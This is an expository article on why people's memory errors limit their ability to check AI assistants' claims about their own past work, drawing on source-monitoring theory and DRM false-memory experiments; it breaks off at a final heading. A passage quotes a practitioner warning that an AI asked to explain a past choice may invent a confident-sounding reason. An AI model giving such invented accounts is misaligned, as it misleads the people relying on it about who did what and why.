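# Human Memory Errors as a Limit on Verifying AI Claims About One's Own Work

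## What it means to check an AI's claim about your own work

An attribution claim is a statement by an AI system that a particular person wrote, said, decided or approved something. Suppose a programmer asks an AI assistant why her project no longer runs an automatic check, and it replies, "you turned this check off in March because it slowed the build". (The build is the automatic process that turns source code into a working program and, in most teams, tests it.) The programmer is the attributed party, the person the claim names and who must say whether it is true. The reliability of her answer depends on how well people remember what they did, wrote and decided, though most colleagues would treat it as final. Psychologists have studied errors in this kind of memory for decades.

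The exchange is invented, but products on the market could produce it. GitHub describes a memory feature for its coding assistant, Copilot, that stores facts about a project, including architectural decisions, and the user's stated or implied preferences. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announces a similar feature for the assistant Claude, which adds topics to its memory while a person chats. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of what ChatGPT stores about its users, found that participants had asked for only 4% of the memories in its data, and that the system had created the other 96% unprompted. Stored memories can also be wrong. *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark for finding such errors, compares a memory system's statements with an annotated list of correct ones.

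### The parts of an attribution claim

The sentence about March contains four claims: that somebody switched the check off, that it was this programmer, that it happened in March, and that she did it because the build was slow. Any of them can be false while the rest are true. A colleague may have done it that same week. She may have done it in May. Or she may have done it in March because the check kept rejecting correct code, and the complaint about a slow build was from another project. A mistake about the reason is probably the easiest to overlook, and it can cause problems because the team uses the reason to decide what to do next. If the problem was speed and the build is now fast, they can turn the check back on, but if the check was rejecting correct code, they need to repair it first.

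Software teams have records for some of these parts. A version control system stores each change to a project's code with its date and the account that made it. For *Decomposing the Rationale of Code Commits*, Al Safwan and Servant (2019) interviewed 20 developers and surveyed another 24 about what they look for when they want to know why code is the way it is. They identified 15 components, including the goal of the change, the alternatives, the constraints and the person who committed it. Version control automatically records the committer, the changed files and the modifications, but nearly everything else depends on somebody writing it down. About 70% of the participants said they record their reasons often or almost always, but the frequency was much lower when the researchers asked about each component separately. One of the components recorded least often was the answer to "Why did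 you make those specific changes and not others?" Even the component labeled "time" is about why a change was made when it was, which a date stamp doesn't explain. The percentages are rough because the sample was small and the researchers found many of the participants through personal contacts. The divide between what the system stores and what people must add is unlikely to depend on the sample, since it follows from how version control works.

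Coding agents, AI programs that edit files and run tests with little supervision, make the reason for a change even harder to establish. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 blog posts, company articles and similar sources on the gap between what software does and what its developers understand about it. Practitioners in these sources describe developers who cannot explain code they merged and reviewers who approve changes they have not fully read. The review does not estimate how common the problem is. Suppose an agent proposed disabling the check and the programmer accepted with one click. The version history would support the claim "you turned this check off", but she may never have had a reason of her own. One of the practitioners warns that an AI asked to explain a past choice may "invent a confident-sounding reason". If the programmer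 never had a reason, she would have no memory of one to compare with the AI's explanation.

### Why people ask the person named

There are still good reasons to ask her. She was there when the change was made, it carries her name, and she will have to account for any fault the missing check lets through. Often nobody else knows the answer. *Maintaining mental models* (LaToza, Venolia and DeLine, 2006), which drew on two surveys and eleven interviews, found that developers spent great effort recovering knowledge about code, partly by interrupting teammates, because that knowledge existed only in people's memories. Twenty years later, practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues still report that the context of past decisions may remain only in developers' heads. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) calls missing or eroded records of goals and reasons "intent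 debt", and *Cognitive Tours* (2026) points out that source code often doesn't record the ideas a developer considered and dropped. One developer interviewed by Al Safwan and Servant would "completely give up" on finding a reason if the system held no record and the author had left the company or stopped writing code.

Fields outside software rely on the person in the same way. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) notes that academic journals may require authors to disclose AI assistance in manuscripts drafted before the rule existed, and that courts may ask lawyers which parts of a filing an AI generated, sometimes months after they filed it. Makers of AI assistants also give users a role in checking. Anthropic tells users that they can read, edit or delete each file in Claude's memory, and that a correction to one file carries over into every later conversation. An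 error that the user reads but doesn't correct presumably carries over too.

All of this assumes that the person credited with the work will remember it well enough to recognise a true claim and notice a false one. Noticing a false claim is the more demanding part. To reject the sentence about March, the programmer needs either a memory that contradicts it, such as being on leave that month, or good reason to think she would remember the edit if she had made it. That reason would be strong for a wedding or a resignation, but it is weak for one line in a settings file among hundreds of small edits that spring.

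### Terms from the study of memory

Psychologists would call the programmer's task recognition, in which a person is shown an item and decides whether she has encountered it before. Free recall is harder. It requires her to produce the item unaided, as she would have to if a colleague asked, "What did you change in March?" In *Recognition Memory*, Yonelinas, Ramey and Riddell (2022) also distinguish tests of whether a person has encountered an item from tests that also ask about its context, such as which of two lists a word was on. A claim about who did what, when and why is mostly about context.

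Source monitoring is the mental process of judging whether a memory came from one's own act, one's own thought, another person, a text or a machine. Johnson and Mitchell's *Source Monitoring* gives the example of someone deciding whether she took her medicine or just thought about taking it. Johnson and her colleagues also developed the leading theory of such judgements, the source monitoring framework. A source-monitoring error is a wrong judgement about the origin of a memory whose content may be correct, as when somebody tells a joke to the person she heard it from. The programmer could make the same kind of mistake if she correctly remembers that the check went off because of the slow build, without realising that she learned this from a colleague's message or from the assistant itself a week earlier.

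Familiarity is the sense of having met something before, without any detail of when or how. *Parallel effects of processing fluency and positive affect on familiarity-based recognition decisions* (Duke, Fiacconi and Köhler, 2014) uses the standard example, the psychologist George Mandler's "butcher on the bus", in which a passenger is sure she knows the man opposite but cannot place him. Recollection is remembering an event together with details of its time, place or circumstances. The passenger recollects when she remembers buying sausages at his shop on Saturday. The paper also describes a family of theories on which people may take the ease of processing something as a sign that they have met it before. If that is right, a smoothly worded sentence about one's own project might feel familiar for reasons that have little to do with whether one has met its content before.

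Gist is the general meaning of an experience, rather than its exact wording or details. A patient may leave the doctor knowing that she should eat less salt but unable to repeat anything the doctor said. Johnson and Mitchell mention a sentence about a man who dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor. Someone who remembers only the gist may later think the sentence was about him breaking it. An attribution claim can likewise fit the gist of a person's work, such as her complaints about slow builds one spring, and still describe something she never did.

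Two further measures, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, describe how well a person tells true from false. For example, a father might find twenty gloves on a school's lost-property table, ten of which belong to his children. His hit rate is the share of his children's gloves that he claims, and his false-alarm rate is the share of the other gloves that he claims. Experimenters call the items that don't belong foils. If he takes all twenty gloves, he has a perfect hit rate but hasn't shown that he can tell his children's gloves from the foils. For attribution claims, the hit rate is the share of true claims that the attributed party accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false claims that they accept.

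Neither a hit rate nor a false-alarm rate means much alone. Yonelinas and colleagues give a made-up example in which group A recognises 78% of the pictures it studied but also accepts 35% of new pictures, while group B recognises 60% and accepts 10%. Group A has the higher hit rate, but its members may simply be readier to say yes, and one pair of figures per group isn't enough to tell whether their memory is better. To learn more, researchers ask people how confident they are in each answer and plot hits against false alarms at each level of confidence. Offices have no such data. If an assistant's claims are mostly true and a programmer agrees with all of them, she will seem to remember her work very well, and her false-alarm rate will stay unknown until a false claim does some damage.

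### Remembering, looking it up, and "that sounds like me"

Suppose the programmer says yes. A colleague who hears this cannot tell from the answer alone how she checked the claim, or whether she checked it at all. She may have relied on memory, recalling the afternoon when the build timed out twice before a demonstration and she edited the settings file. She may have looked at a contemporaneous record, meaning one made automatically at the time of the act, such as a version history or a conversation log, and found the change under her name with a date in March. Or she may have done neither, and the claim merely sounds right to her because she dislikes slow builds, was working on that project in the spring, and thinks it is the sort of thing she would do.

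Research on autobiographical memory supports the distinction between remembering an act and finding it plausible. Scoboria, Jackson and colleagues (2014), in *The role of belief in occurrence within autobiographical memory*, treat believing that an event happened and recollecting it as distinct judgements that draw on different information. Belief depends heavily on whether the event is plausible, while recollection goes with sensory detail, emotion and a feeling of reliving the event. Most adults believe without hesitation that they had a fourth birthday, but few can recall it. A person may therefore sincerely confirm an attribution claim because she believes it, without recollecting the act. She may not notice the difference, especially if she is only asked for a yes or a no.

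Records avoid that problem where they exist, but some can support more than others. GitHub has Copilot store each fact about a project with citations to the code behind it, and the software compares those citations with the current code before it uses the fact. For a user's preferences, which may come with direct quotations from the user, the company says only that Copilot uses its "best judgment" to confirm that they still apply. A comparison with the current code can establish that the check is off, but not who wanted it off or why. A conversation log might show this if the programmer discussed the matter with an assistant at the time, and Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains how paying users can have Claude search their earlier chats. The assistant's stored summary is weaker evidence than the conversation itself. If the claim about March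 came from such a summary, finding the same sentence there confirms only that the system had stored it.

People probably mix these methods within a single answer. The programmer opens the version history, finds her name and a date in March, and says yes to the whole sentence. She has checked the act, the person and the date against a record, but accepted the reason because it sounded right.

### Where the evidence comes from

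Several bodies of work bear on how often such answers are wrong. Theoretical work addresses how people judge the origin of a memory. Some laboratory experiments use word lists. In others, experimenters hand people altered versions of their own answers or tell them that they did things they did not do. Newer studies look at people who write or program with AI. Evidence from outside the laboratory includes surveys and users' reports, some describing cases in which an AI system credited somebody with words or decisions that were not theirs.

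Few studies test the programmer's situation directly, and Zindulka and colleagues note that little is known about source memory in work with AI. A direct test would take people's real past work, wait weeks or months, have an AI system make both true and false claims about it, and count how many of each the people accept. Zindulka and colleagues' own study comes fairly close. Their 184 participants thought up short ideas for solving a set of problems and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later they saw 40 of their own items mixed with 20 foils and had to say whether they had worked on each one and, if so, whether the idea and the sentence came from themselves or from the AI. But nobody suggested an answer to them, whereas the programmer hears the AI's claim before she has searched her memory. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) did test false claims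 about people's own decisions. Its 50 participants chose the better of two AI responses, and on some trials the experimenters then presented the rejected response as the chosen one. However, each decision was a preference between two unfamiliar texts, and the participants had none of the history with them that a programmer has with her own project.

Most claims about the programmer must therefore be inferred from similar cases like these. In word-list experiments, the researcher knows exactly what each participant saw, but participants have no reason to care about the material. Reports from everyday use concern real work with real consequences, but there is often no independent record of what the person did.

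## Theory: how people judge where a memory came from

Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out the source monitoring framework in their 1993 paper *Source Monitoring*, and applied it to eyewitness testimony, unconscious plagiarism and fiction that people come to take for fact. Its central idea is that a memory carries no label of its origin. When the programmer thinks about the disabled check, she has to infer whether the memory comes from her own act, a colleague's message or something the assistant wrote. She does this from whatever details come to mind, much as people guess the decade of an undated photograph from the clothes and cars.

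### How the judgement works

The process begins during the event, when the brain stores some of the event's features and binds them together. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) lists four kinds of feature: context, such as time and place; sensory detail, such as colour or pitch; meaning and emotion; and "cognitive operations", the mental work of reasoning about something or producing it. According to Johnson and Mitchell's *Source Monitoring*, people later make more source errors if they divided their attention or focused on their own emotions during the event.

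Later, a question or a claim brings some of the features back, and the person compares them with what she expects from each possible source. If the programmer edited the settings file herself, she would expect to remember hunting for the right line. If a colleague told her about it, she might expect to remember a face or a chat window. But memories from different sources can have similar features. Some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, and a colleague's detailed account may leave a more detailed memory than a ten-second edit. Johnson and her colleagues hold that accurate and inaccurate judgements come from the same mechanisms. People do rate their false memories as less detailed on average, but this difference is a weak guide to whether a particular memory is accurate.

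Most of these judgements are quick, but sometimes a slower one follows, in which the person searches for more information and reasons about it. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, a person vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, but rejects the memory after recalling that Frank was out of town. People can also use outside evidence at this stage, such as a train ticket, which Garrison and colleagues say could raise confidence in a memory. People are more likely to make the effort if a mistake would have bad consequences. The programmer would probably think harder about the March edit during an inquiry into a serious fault than if the assistant mentioned it in passing.

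Sometimes people recall no useful detail about where a memory came from, so they guess. Wulff (2020), in *The Nature of Knowledge Reliance in Source Guessing*, describes an experiment by Kuhlmann and colleagues in which a young speaker and an old speaker each presented equal numbers of statements that sounded typical of young people and of old people. When participants couldn't remember who had made a statement, they were more likely than chance to choose the speaker whose age fit it. People also learn patterns during a task, and Wulff reviews evidence that these tend to override stereotypes when the two conflict.

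Such guesses are often right. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides she must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it matches the newspaper's politics. The method fails when a case breaks the usual pattern. A programmer who normally looks after the build settings will usually be right to assume that she made any change to them. But an AI assistant that attributes a change to her may have inferred this from the same habit. Her agreement then adds little evidence, because both of them would be wrong about a change that somebody else made.

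In *Misremembrance of Options Past*, Mather, Shafir and Johnson asked people who had chosen between options to recall which features belonged to each. Participants tended to credit more positive features to the option they had chosen, including features it never had. A programmer might therefore accept a flattering reason for a past decision more readily than an embarrassing one, although the experiment did not test how people respond to reasons suggested by someone else.

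### Telling what happened from what one imagined

The framework grew out of a 1981 theory by Johnson and Carol Raye about reality monitoring, which is how people tell memories of things that happened from memories of things they only thought or imagined. The programmer needs reality monitoring if she once planned to turn off the check and now has to say whether she did. Johnson and Raye proposed that memories of real events usually contain more sensory and contextual detail, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the mental work of making them up. People use both kinds of evidence, so they should be more likely to mistake an imagined event for a real one if it resembles a real event or took little work to imagine.

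Johnson, Foley and Leach (1988), in *The consequences for memory of imagining in another person's voice*, tested whether people mistake imagined words for heard ones more often when the imagined voice resembles the real one. Their 24 students heard an assistant say some words and imagined others. One group imagined the words in their own voice, another in a different assistant's voice, and a third in the voice of the assistant they were listening to. A few minutes later, the students took a surprise test that also included new words. Those who had used their own voice called 12% of the imagined words "heard", compared with 17% for those who had used the other assistant's voice and 44% for those who had used the speaker's. All three groups were about equally good at telling old words from new ones, so the difference lay in how they judged the source. The groups had only seven to nine members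 each, but a second experiment with 15 women and a recorded voice again found more errors for the speaker's voice (35%) than for the participant's own (18%).

The evidence on mental work comes from Finke, Johnson and Shyi (1988), *Memory confusions for real and imagined completions of symmetrical visual patterns*. They showed people halves of symmetrical shapes. Participants found it easier to imagine the missing half when the shape was symmetrical about a vertical line than when it was turned by 90 degrees. In a second experiment, the researchers showed 96 new participants a mixture of whole and half shapes, and told some of them to complete the halves in their minds. Later, all the participants had to say which shapes had appeared whole. Imagining the missing halves made people worse at this only for the easy shapes. With the hard ones, people apparently used the effort they remembered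 as a clue that part of the shape had been missing.

Finke and colleagues thought that people were especially likely to remember an event as entirely perceived when they had partly perceived and partly generated it. Writing with an AI system produces much material of this kind, for instance when a person types half a line of code and the software finishes it. Their prediction is that the person may later credit her own half to the software. Separate evidence is needed to show that people also claim the software's half as their own.

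### Familiarity and recollection

The source monitoring framework describes the evidence people use, and researchers have also asked how many kinds of evidence there are. In the two-process account, associated with Larry Jacoby and Andrew Yonelinas, familiarity and recollection are separate processes, and a person can have one without the other. The simplest way to study them is to ask participants whether they "remember" an item or merely "know" it. *Who Said What?* links "remember" answers to recollection and "know" answers to familiarity. Another method is to make people answer very quickly. These experiments show that people can tell old items from new ones before they can tell which of the old items they saw and which they imagined.

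Jacoby also devised a way to estimate the two processes from yes-or-no answers. Suppose participants read one list of words and hear another. In an inclusion test they accept any word from either list, and in an exclusion test they accept only words they heard. Now take a word they read. Let R be the probability that a person recollects reading it, and F the probability that, without recollection, it feels familiar enough for her to say yes. Assuming the two processes are independent,

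- in the inclusion test she accepts the word with probability R + (1 − R)F;
- in the exclusion test recollection makes her reject it, so she accepts it with probability (1 − R)F.

Subtracting the exclusion rate from the inclusion rate gives R. If people accept 80% of such words in the inclusion test and 30% in the exclusion test, R is 0.5 and F is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. The programmer is in a similar position to people taking the exclusion test when she faces a false claim about something she has read. The content is familiar, and she can reject it only if she recollects where she saw it or has some other reason to doubt it.

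These equations leave out how willing a person is to say yes. Yonelinas, Regehr and Jacoby (1995), in *Incorporating response bias in a dual-process theory of memory*, dealt with this by treating familiarity as a graded signal with a threshold that each person sets, and recollection as all-or-nothing.

Other researchers think one graded signal is enough. In their view, every item produces some memory evidence, old items produce more on average, and a person says yes when the evidence exceeds a certain level. "Remembering" is then mostly a name for strong evidence. *Strategic Processes In False Recognition Memory* points out that such accounts can also explain the timing results, because a person may process some features of an item quickly and others later within the same judgement. Brainerd, Gomes and Moran take an intermediate position, arguing that recollection itself takes distinct forms,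 which researchers can model as either all-or-none or graded.

The choice of theory affects how one scores people's memory. In the made-up example from Yonelinas and colleagues, group A has 78% hits and 35% false alarms, and group B has 60% and 10%. If memory is a single graded signal that varies equally for old and new pictures, the usual measure of sensitivity (d′, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations) is about 1.16 for A and 1.53 for B, so B has the better memory. But if people either remember a picture or guess, the share they remember is (0.78 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or 66%, for A and 56% for B, so A has the better memory. Both models may be wrong, but judging how well a programmer remembers her work still requires some theory of memory as well as her answers.

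Which account is right also affects what to ask her. If recollection is a separate process, asking "What do you remember about doing it?" could bring out evidence that a yes-or-no answer would leave out. If there is only one signal, the question would add less, perhaps little more than asking how sure she is. Under both accounts, she can be certain that she has met something before and still be wrong about where.

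### When easy reading feels like memory

People read a word or a name more easily if they have read it before. They notice the ease but not its cause, and may explain it wrongly. *The more "mental miles" traveled during daydreaming task, the greater one's susceptibility to false fame* describes the best-known demonstration, the false fame effect. Participants read aloud a list of non-famous names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, and then picked out the famous names from a longer list, either immediately or 24 hours later. Immediately afterwards, they could recall that Weisdorf had been on the first list. A day later, many had forgotten this but still read his name easily, and they were more likely to call him famous than somebody whose name they had never read.

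The paper also recounts the case of a ticket agent who identified a sailor as the man who had robbed him. The sailor proved he had been elsewhere, and had looked familiar because the agent had sold him tickets several times. The agent correctly sensed that he had seen the sailor before, but wrongly connected that familiarity with the robbery.

Something similar could happen to a person who reads an AI's account of her work more than once. If she reads in an assistant's summary on Monday that she chose a certain database, the statement may be easier to take in when she rereads it on Thursday, and she could take that ease as a sign that she remembers choosing it. This extrapolates from names to whole statements. The false fame effect depends on having read the name before, so it gives no reason to think that a claim she has never seen would have the same effect because it is well written.

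### Memory for one's own products

Attribution claims concern things a person supposedly made or did, and people tend to remember what they produced themselves better than what someone else gave them. Psychologists call this the generation effect. Garrison and colleagues tested a version of it by showing 45 adults familiar word pairs, either whole ("Laurel and Hardy") or with the second word left for participants to supply. Recognition, scored as hits minus false alarms, was 89.8% for words they had supplied and 82.8% for words they had been given. It was also higher when participants said the pair aloud (89.4%) than when they thought it silently (83.2%). Each test came within minutes, so the figures don't measure what people retain after a month.

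Better memory for an item doesn't guarantee better memory for its source. In *Monitoring item and source information*, Jurica and Shimamura (1999) simulated a conversation in which participants answered questions or read statements presented by three faces on a screen. Answering improved memory for the items but made people worse at saying which face an item came from. *How generation affects source memory* objects that this procedure never tested participants on the words they had produced themselves. When participants were tested on such words, producing a word helped them remember its source too. The benefit to source memory may therefore be limited to what the person contributed to the exchange.

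In *Destination Memory*, Gopie and MacLeod found that people are worse at remembering whom they told something than who told them something. This is a reason for caution about an AI assistant's claims such as "you told me last week that you wanted this", since the person may well remember saying it but be unsure whether she said it to the assistant or to a colleague.

The generation effect should help people confirm true claims about their work, but another tendency inclines them to deny authorship. People often believe that they would remember producing something, so when an item brings back no trace of mental effort, they conclude that it came from someone else. Johnson and Raye called this the "it had to be you" effect. In the first experiment with imagined voices, students who had imagined words in their own voice called 15% of the new words "heard" and only 2% "imagined". *When False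 Recognition Meets Metacognition* (2002) examines the related distinctiveness heuristic, by which people reject an item because they would expect to remember it more distinctly if they had really encountered it.

The direction of the effect isn't fixed. In the second experiment by Johnson and colleagues, participants called 7% of new words "heard" and 10% "imagined". The difference is tiny, but it is in the direction we would expect if people guessed the more common source, since two thirds of the words in that experiment were imagined. Hunter Hoffman offered another explanation in 1997, that people credit new items to whichever source usually leaves weaker memories. *An alternative conceptualization to memory "strength" in reality monitoring* (1999) disputes this on the grounds that the bias can appear even when people recognise items from both sources equally well. If Hoffman is right,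 someone whose own contributions leave weak memories, perhaps because she mostly approves what an agent proposes, might start crediting unfamiliar items to herself.

Garrison and colleagues found that participants more often mistook words they had supplied for words they had been given than the reverse. But they counted these mistakes as a share of all errors, and participants forgot fewer of the words they had supplied, so the measure may have contributed to the asymmetry. For physical actions, *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* reports that people made both kinds of error, remembering actions they had watched as their own and their own actions as ones they had watched. A programmer who watches an agent edit files is arguably closer to this case than to the word task.

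### Predictions for attribution claims

The theory makes four predictions about when the attributed party will answer wrongly. These predictions come mostly from experiments with words and shapes, and testing them requires studies of real work and of suggestion.

- Errors should rise with delay. In the example above, people wrongly accept 30% of the words they should exclude. If R then falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and F stays at 0.6, they will accept 48%, while correct acceptances in the inclusion test drop from 80% to 68%. The size of the rise depends on recollection fading faster than familiarity. If F also fell, to 0.4, wrong acceptances would barely change, at 32%.

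- Errors should rise with similarity between a person's own material and other material. Henkel and Franklin, in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, found that people were more likely to claim they had seen an imagined object the more real objects they had seen that resembled it. An assistant that copies a programmer's naming habits, or a writer's style, would remove some of the clues that separate its work from theirs. *All types of recognition errors are (at least partly) attributable to misleading memory evidence* adds that when new items closely resemble old ones, people accept them partly because memory misleads them, and not only because they guess. Telling people to guess less would then solve only part of the problem.

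- Errors should be more common for work that took little effort. Accepting a suggestion with one keystroke leaves few traces of mental work, and so does skimming a change before approving it. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* notes that poor attention harms memory for the source more than recognition of the item. Returning to an idea should help, since Johnson, Raye and Durso (1980), in *Reality monitoring*, found that people who had produced the same word twice were less likely to credit it to someone else.

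- False claims should be harder to reject when they contain details. People treat the when, where and why of an event as signs that they remember it, and a claim about March and a slow build provides some of these in advance. Details at the time of the test can change what people seem to recollect: if they hear a test word in a man's voice, they become more likely to remember that a man said it originally, even if a woman did.

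The "it had to be you" effect complicates the last of these. A programmer who doesn't remember an edit would tend to say that somebody else made it. The assistant pushes her the other way by claiming that she made it and giving a plausible reason, and the source monitoring framework doesn't predict how strong each influence will be. If her own tendency is stronger, she will reject most false claims, along with many true ones about small edits she has forgotten. If the assistant's influence is stronger, she will accept both.

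## Word-list experiments: remembering words that were never shown

The source monitoring framework predicts that people will have trouble rejecting something they never encountered if it closely resembles things they did. Psychologists often study this error with the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) procedure, which uses only lists of ordinary words. An experimenter might read out *bed, rest, awake, tired, dream, wake, night, blanket, doze, slumber, snore, pillow, peace, yawn* and *drowsy*.

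All fifteen words are associates of "sleep", meaning words that people tend to say first when they hear it. "Sleep" itself is not on the list, but many people include it when they then write down the words they heard or pick them out of a longer list. Researchers call the missing word the critical lure.

### The original experiments

Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, took the idea from a 1959 paper by James Deese that other researchers had largely overlooked. Deese wanted to predict which wrong words people would write down after hearing a list. He made 36 lists, each with 12 associates of a missing word. Some lists reliably led people to recall the missing word, but others did not, and the list for "butterfly" never did. The lists worked when their words brought the missing word to mind. The words on the "butterfly" list don't make people think of butterflies,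 even though people think of those words when they hear "butterfly." Deese measured in a separate group how often each list's words prompted the missing word, and this correlated at .87 with how often people falsely recalled it.

For their first experiment, Roediger and McDermott read six lists of 12 words, nearly all taken from Deese's most effective lists, to 36 students at Rice University. After each list, the students had two and a half minutes to write down the words and were told not to guess. They recalled 65% of the words they had heard. They also wrote down the missing word after 40% of the lists, about as often as they recalled a word from the middle of a list. Other wrong words appeared after only 14% of the lists, so the students weren't guessing freely. In a recognition test a few minutes later, they accepted 86% of the words they had heard and 84% of the missing words, but only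 21% of words weakly related to a list and 2% of unrelated words.

In the second experiment, 30 students heard 16 lists of 15 words. They wrote down the words after half of the lists and did arithmetic after the other half. They falsely recalled the missing words 55% of the time, more often than in the first experiment, and correctly recalled 47% of the words from the middle of the lists. In the recognition test at the end, the students also marked whether they "remembered" or merely "knew" each word they accepted. They were told to choose "remember" only if they could relive hearing the word, for instance by recalling something about the speaker's voice. In most earlier experiments people had labelled their errors "know", and Roediger and McDermott expected the same here. Instead, when students had already recalled a list, they said they remembered 72% of the missing words they accepted,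 the same share as for words they had really heard. For lists followed by arithmetic, they said they remembered 53% of the missing words they accepted and 63% of the words they had heard and accepted.

Recalling a list also made students more likely to accept its missing word later (81%, against 72% after arithmetic). Students who had written the missing word down during recall later accepted it 93% of the time. That last figure shows only a correlation, since the same words may have been easy to misremember both times. Still, someone who mistakenly lists a decision as her own in a project summary may well be surer that she made it the next time somebody asks.

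Later studies with different participants have found similar rates. *False Memory ≠ False Memory* (Ost, Blank and colleagues, 2013) tested 120 students in Portsmouth. *Age-related changes in susceptibility to false memories in different tasks* (Devitt and Foster, 2025) tested younger and older adults online.

| Share of words accepted | Words really presented | Missing words | Words from no list |
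| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roediger and McDermott, first experiment | 86% | 84% | 2% |
| Roediger and McDermott, second experiment, lists recalled first | 79% | 81% | 11–16% |
| Roediger and McDermott, second experiment, lists not recalled | 65% | 72% | 11–16% |
| Ost and colleagues | 85% | 68% | 3% |
| Devitt and Foster, aged 18–35 | 82% | 67% | 19% |
| Devitt and Foster, aged 65–92 | 87% | 71% | 8% |

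A false-alarm rate depends heavily on which unheard words are used as foils. In the first experiment, the students' sensitivity (d′) is about 3.1, which is excellent, when the foils are unrelated words. It drops below 0.1 when the foils are the missing words, which the students could hardly tell from the words they had heard.

### Activation or gist

Researchers have two main explanations for the error. In the activation-monitoring framework, which Roediger and McDermott developed with colleagues, the error happens in two steps. First, hearing "bed" slightly activates related words in memory, including "sleep", and later words on the list activate "sleep" again and again. Later, "sleep" comes to mind easily, and the person has to judge whether she heard it or only thought of it. If she wrongly decides that she heard it, she has made a source-monitoring error.

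Deese's correlation supports this account. The review *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm* also reports that false recall depends more on how strongly the list words bring the missing word to mind than on any other known predictor, and that for false recognition this strength ranks second. An experiment in *Creating False Memories of Words With or Without Recognition of List Items* adds further support. People saw the lists at two seconds, a quarter of a second or 20 milliseconds per word, and falsely recognised related words at every speed. Twenty milliseconds seems too short for anyone to work out what a list is about, so at least part of the process is probably automatic.

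The other explanation is Brainerd and Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory. According to *A registered report testing the effect of sleep on Deese-Roediger-McDermott false memory*, people store two traces of a list in parallel. The verbatim trace holds surface features of each word, such as the voice or the typeface, and the gist trace holds what the words mean and how they relate. Retrieving a verbatim trace helps people recognise the words they heard and reject "sleep". Retrieving the gist trace also helps them recognise the words they heard, but it makes "sleep" seem right too.

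Verbatim traces generally fade faster than gist, so the theory predicts that true and false memories will change differently over time. *The Deese/Roediger–McDermott (DRM) illusion in short-term memory* tested people over short intervals and found that a longer delay had opposite effects on true and false recognition. Roediger and McDermott describe a similar result with pictures. Posner and Keele showed people distorted versions of a dot pattern, and those people later recognised the undistorted original, which they had never seen. Over a week, their memory of the original faded less than their memory of the patterns they had seen.

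The two theories are compatible, and each may be right about part of the process. For a programmer judging a claim about work she did months ago, fuzzy-trace theory is more worrying, because the details that would let her reject a false claim fade first. On the activation account, she is also more likely to accept a claim if her real work would have made her think of the act at the time. For example, a programmer who spent a week dealing with slow builds may well have thought of turning the check off.

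Neither a sense of activation nor gist obviously explains why people say they *remember* hearing "sleep". Roediger and McDermott suggested that some participants had thought of the word while listening to the list, or had written it on the earlier recall test, and later confused this with hearing it. They also thought people could mistake the ease with which "sleep" comes to mind for a memory of hearing it, especially if they can clearly imagine the speaker saying it.

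### Warnings, pictures and time

Telling people about the error reduces it but doesn't remove it. In *Remembering words not presented in lists*, Gallo, Roberts and Seamon (1997) warned some participants about the illusion before testing them. In *Attempting to avoid illusory memories*, McDermott and Roediger (1998) combined explicit warnings with an immediate test. People in both studies still accepted missing words, though less often than without a warning. Roediger and McDermott had already seen the effect in informal demonstrations with graduate students who knew what the experimenters were trying to do.

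*Strategic Processes In False Recognition Memory* reports that forewarning made participants more reluctant to accept words in general but did not shrink the false recognition effect. If the same happened with attribution claims, warning the programmer that the assistant sometimes gets things wrong would lead them to deny more true claims along with the false ones. Extra time was more useful, as the error was weaker when participants had longer to decide than when they had to answer at once.

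Distinctive material can have a larger effect. Schacter, Israel and Racine (1999), in *Suppressing False Recognition in Younger and Older Adults*, played 14 lists to 36 Harvard students and 36 older adults. Half of each group saw a line drawing with every word, and the other half saw the word in print. Students who saw print accepted 66% of the missing words, and those who saw drawings accepted 35%. For the older adults, the figures were 72% and 46%. The drawings barely changed how many real list words people accepted (79% and 78% for the students).

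Schacter and colleagues thought that the people who saw drawings were using the distinctiveness heuristic, rejecting any word for which they couldn't remember a picture. This works only if every word came with a picture, so in a second experiment they showed each of 24 younger and 24 older adults drawings for half of the lists and print for the rest. The advantage of drawings disappeared, with younger adults accepting 49% of the missing words from printed lists and 47% from lists with drawings, and older adults accepting 66% and 63%. The younger adults' rates lie between the two from the first experiment, so seeing some pictures may have made them a little more careful about all the words, but this compares different groups of people.

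A programmer who types every change by hand is like someone who saw only drawings. If she doesn't remember making an edit, that is a reason to doubt that she made it. But if she types some changes and accepts others from an agent with one keystroke, she is closer to the people in the second experiment, and she may have approved an edit she doesn't remember.

People also differ in how much detail their memories contain. Warner, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm*, found that participants who did better on other tests of memory for specific details recalled more of the real words and fewer words that were never shown.

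### How much confidence helps

In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, students rated their confidence in each answer. They were sure they had heard 75% of the real list words and 58% of the missing words, but close to none of the unrelated and weakly related words. High confidence was therefore a good sign that a word was either a list word or a missing word, but a poor guide to which. The students were sure that a missing word was new only 8% of the time, compared with 80% for unrelated words. A colleague who asks "are you sure?" after the programmer says "yes" would catch some careless answers, but perhaps few of the errors she makes because a false claim fits well with the rest of her work.

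People make fewer of these errors in what they volunteer. *An Output-Bound Perspective on False Memories* (Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith, 2011) examines DRM errors by measuring how much of what people report is correct. In the first experiment, students wrote down about eight words per list, of which about half a word on average, or roughly 6%, was wrong. The same students accepted 84% of the missing words when they saw them on a test sheet. Recalling the lists first may explain part of that increase, but the results suggest that what the programmer says unprompted about March deserves more trust than her agreement with a sentence someone else has written.

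### A false claim as a missing word

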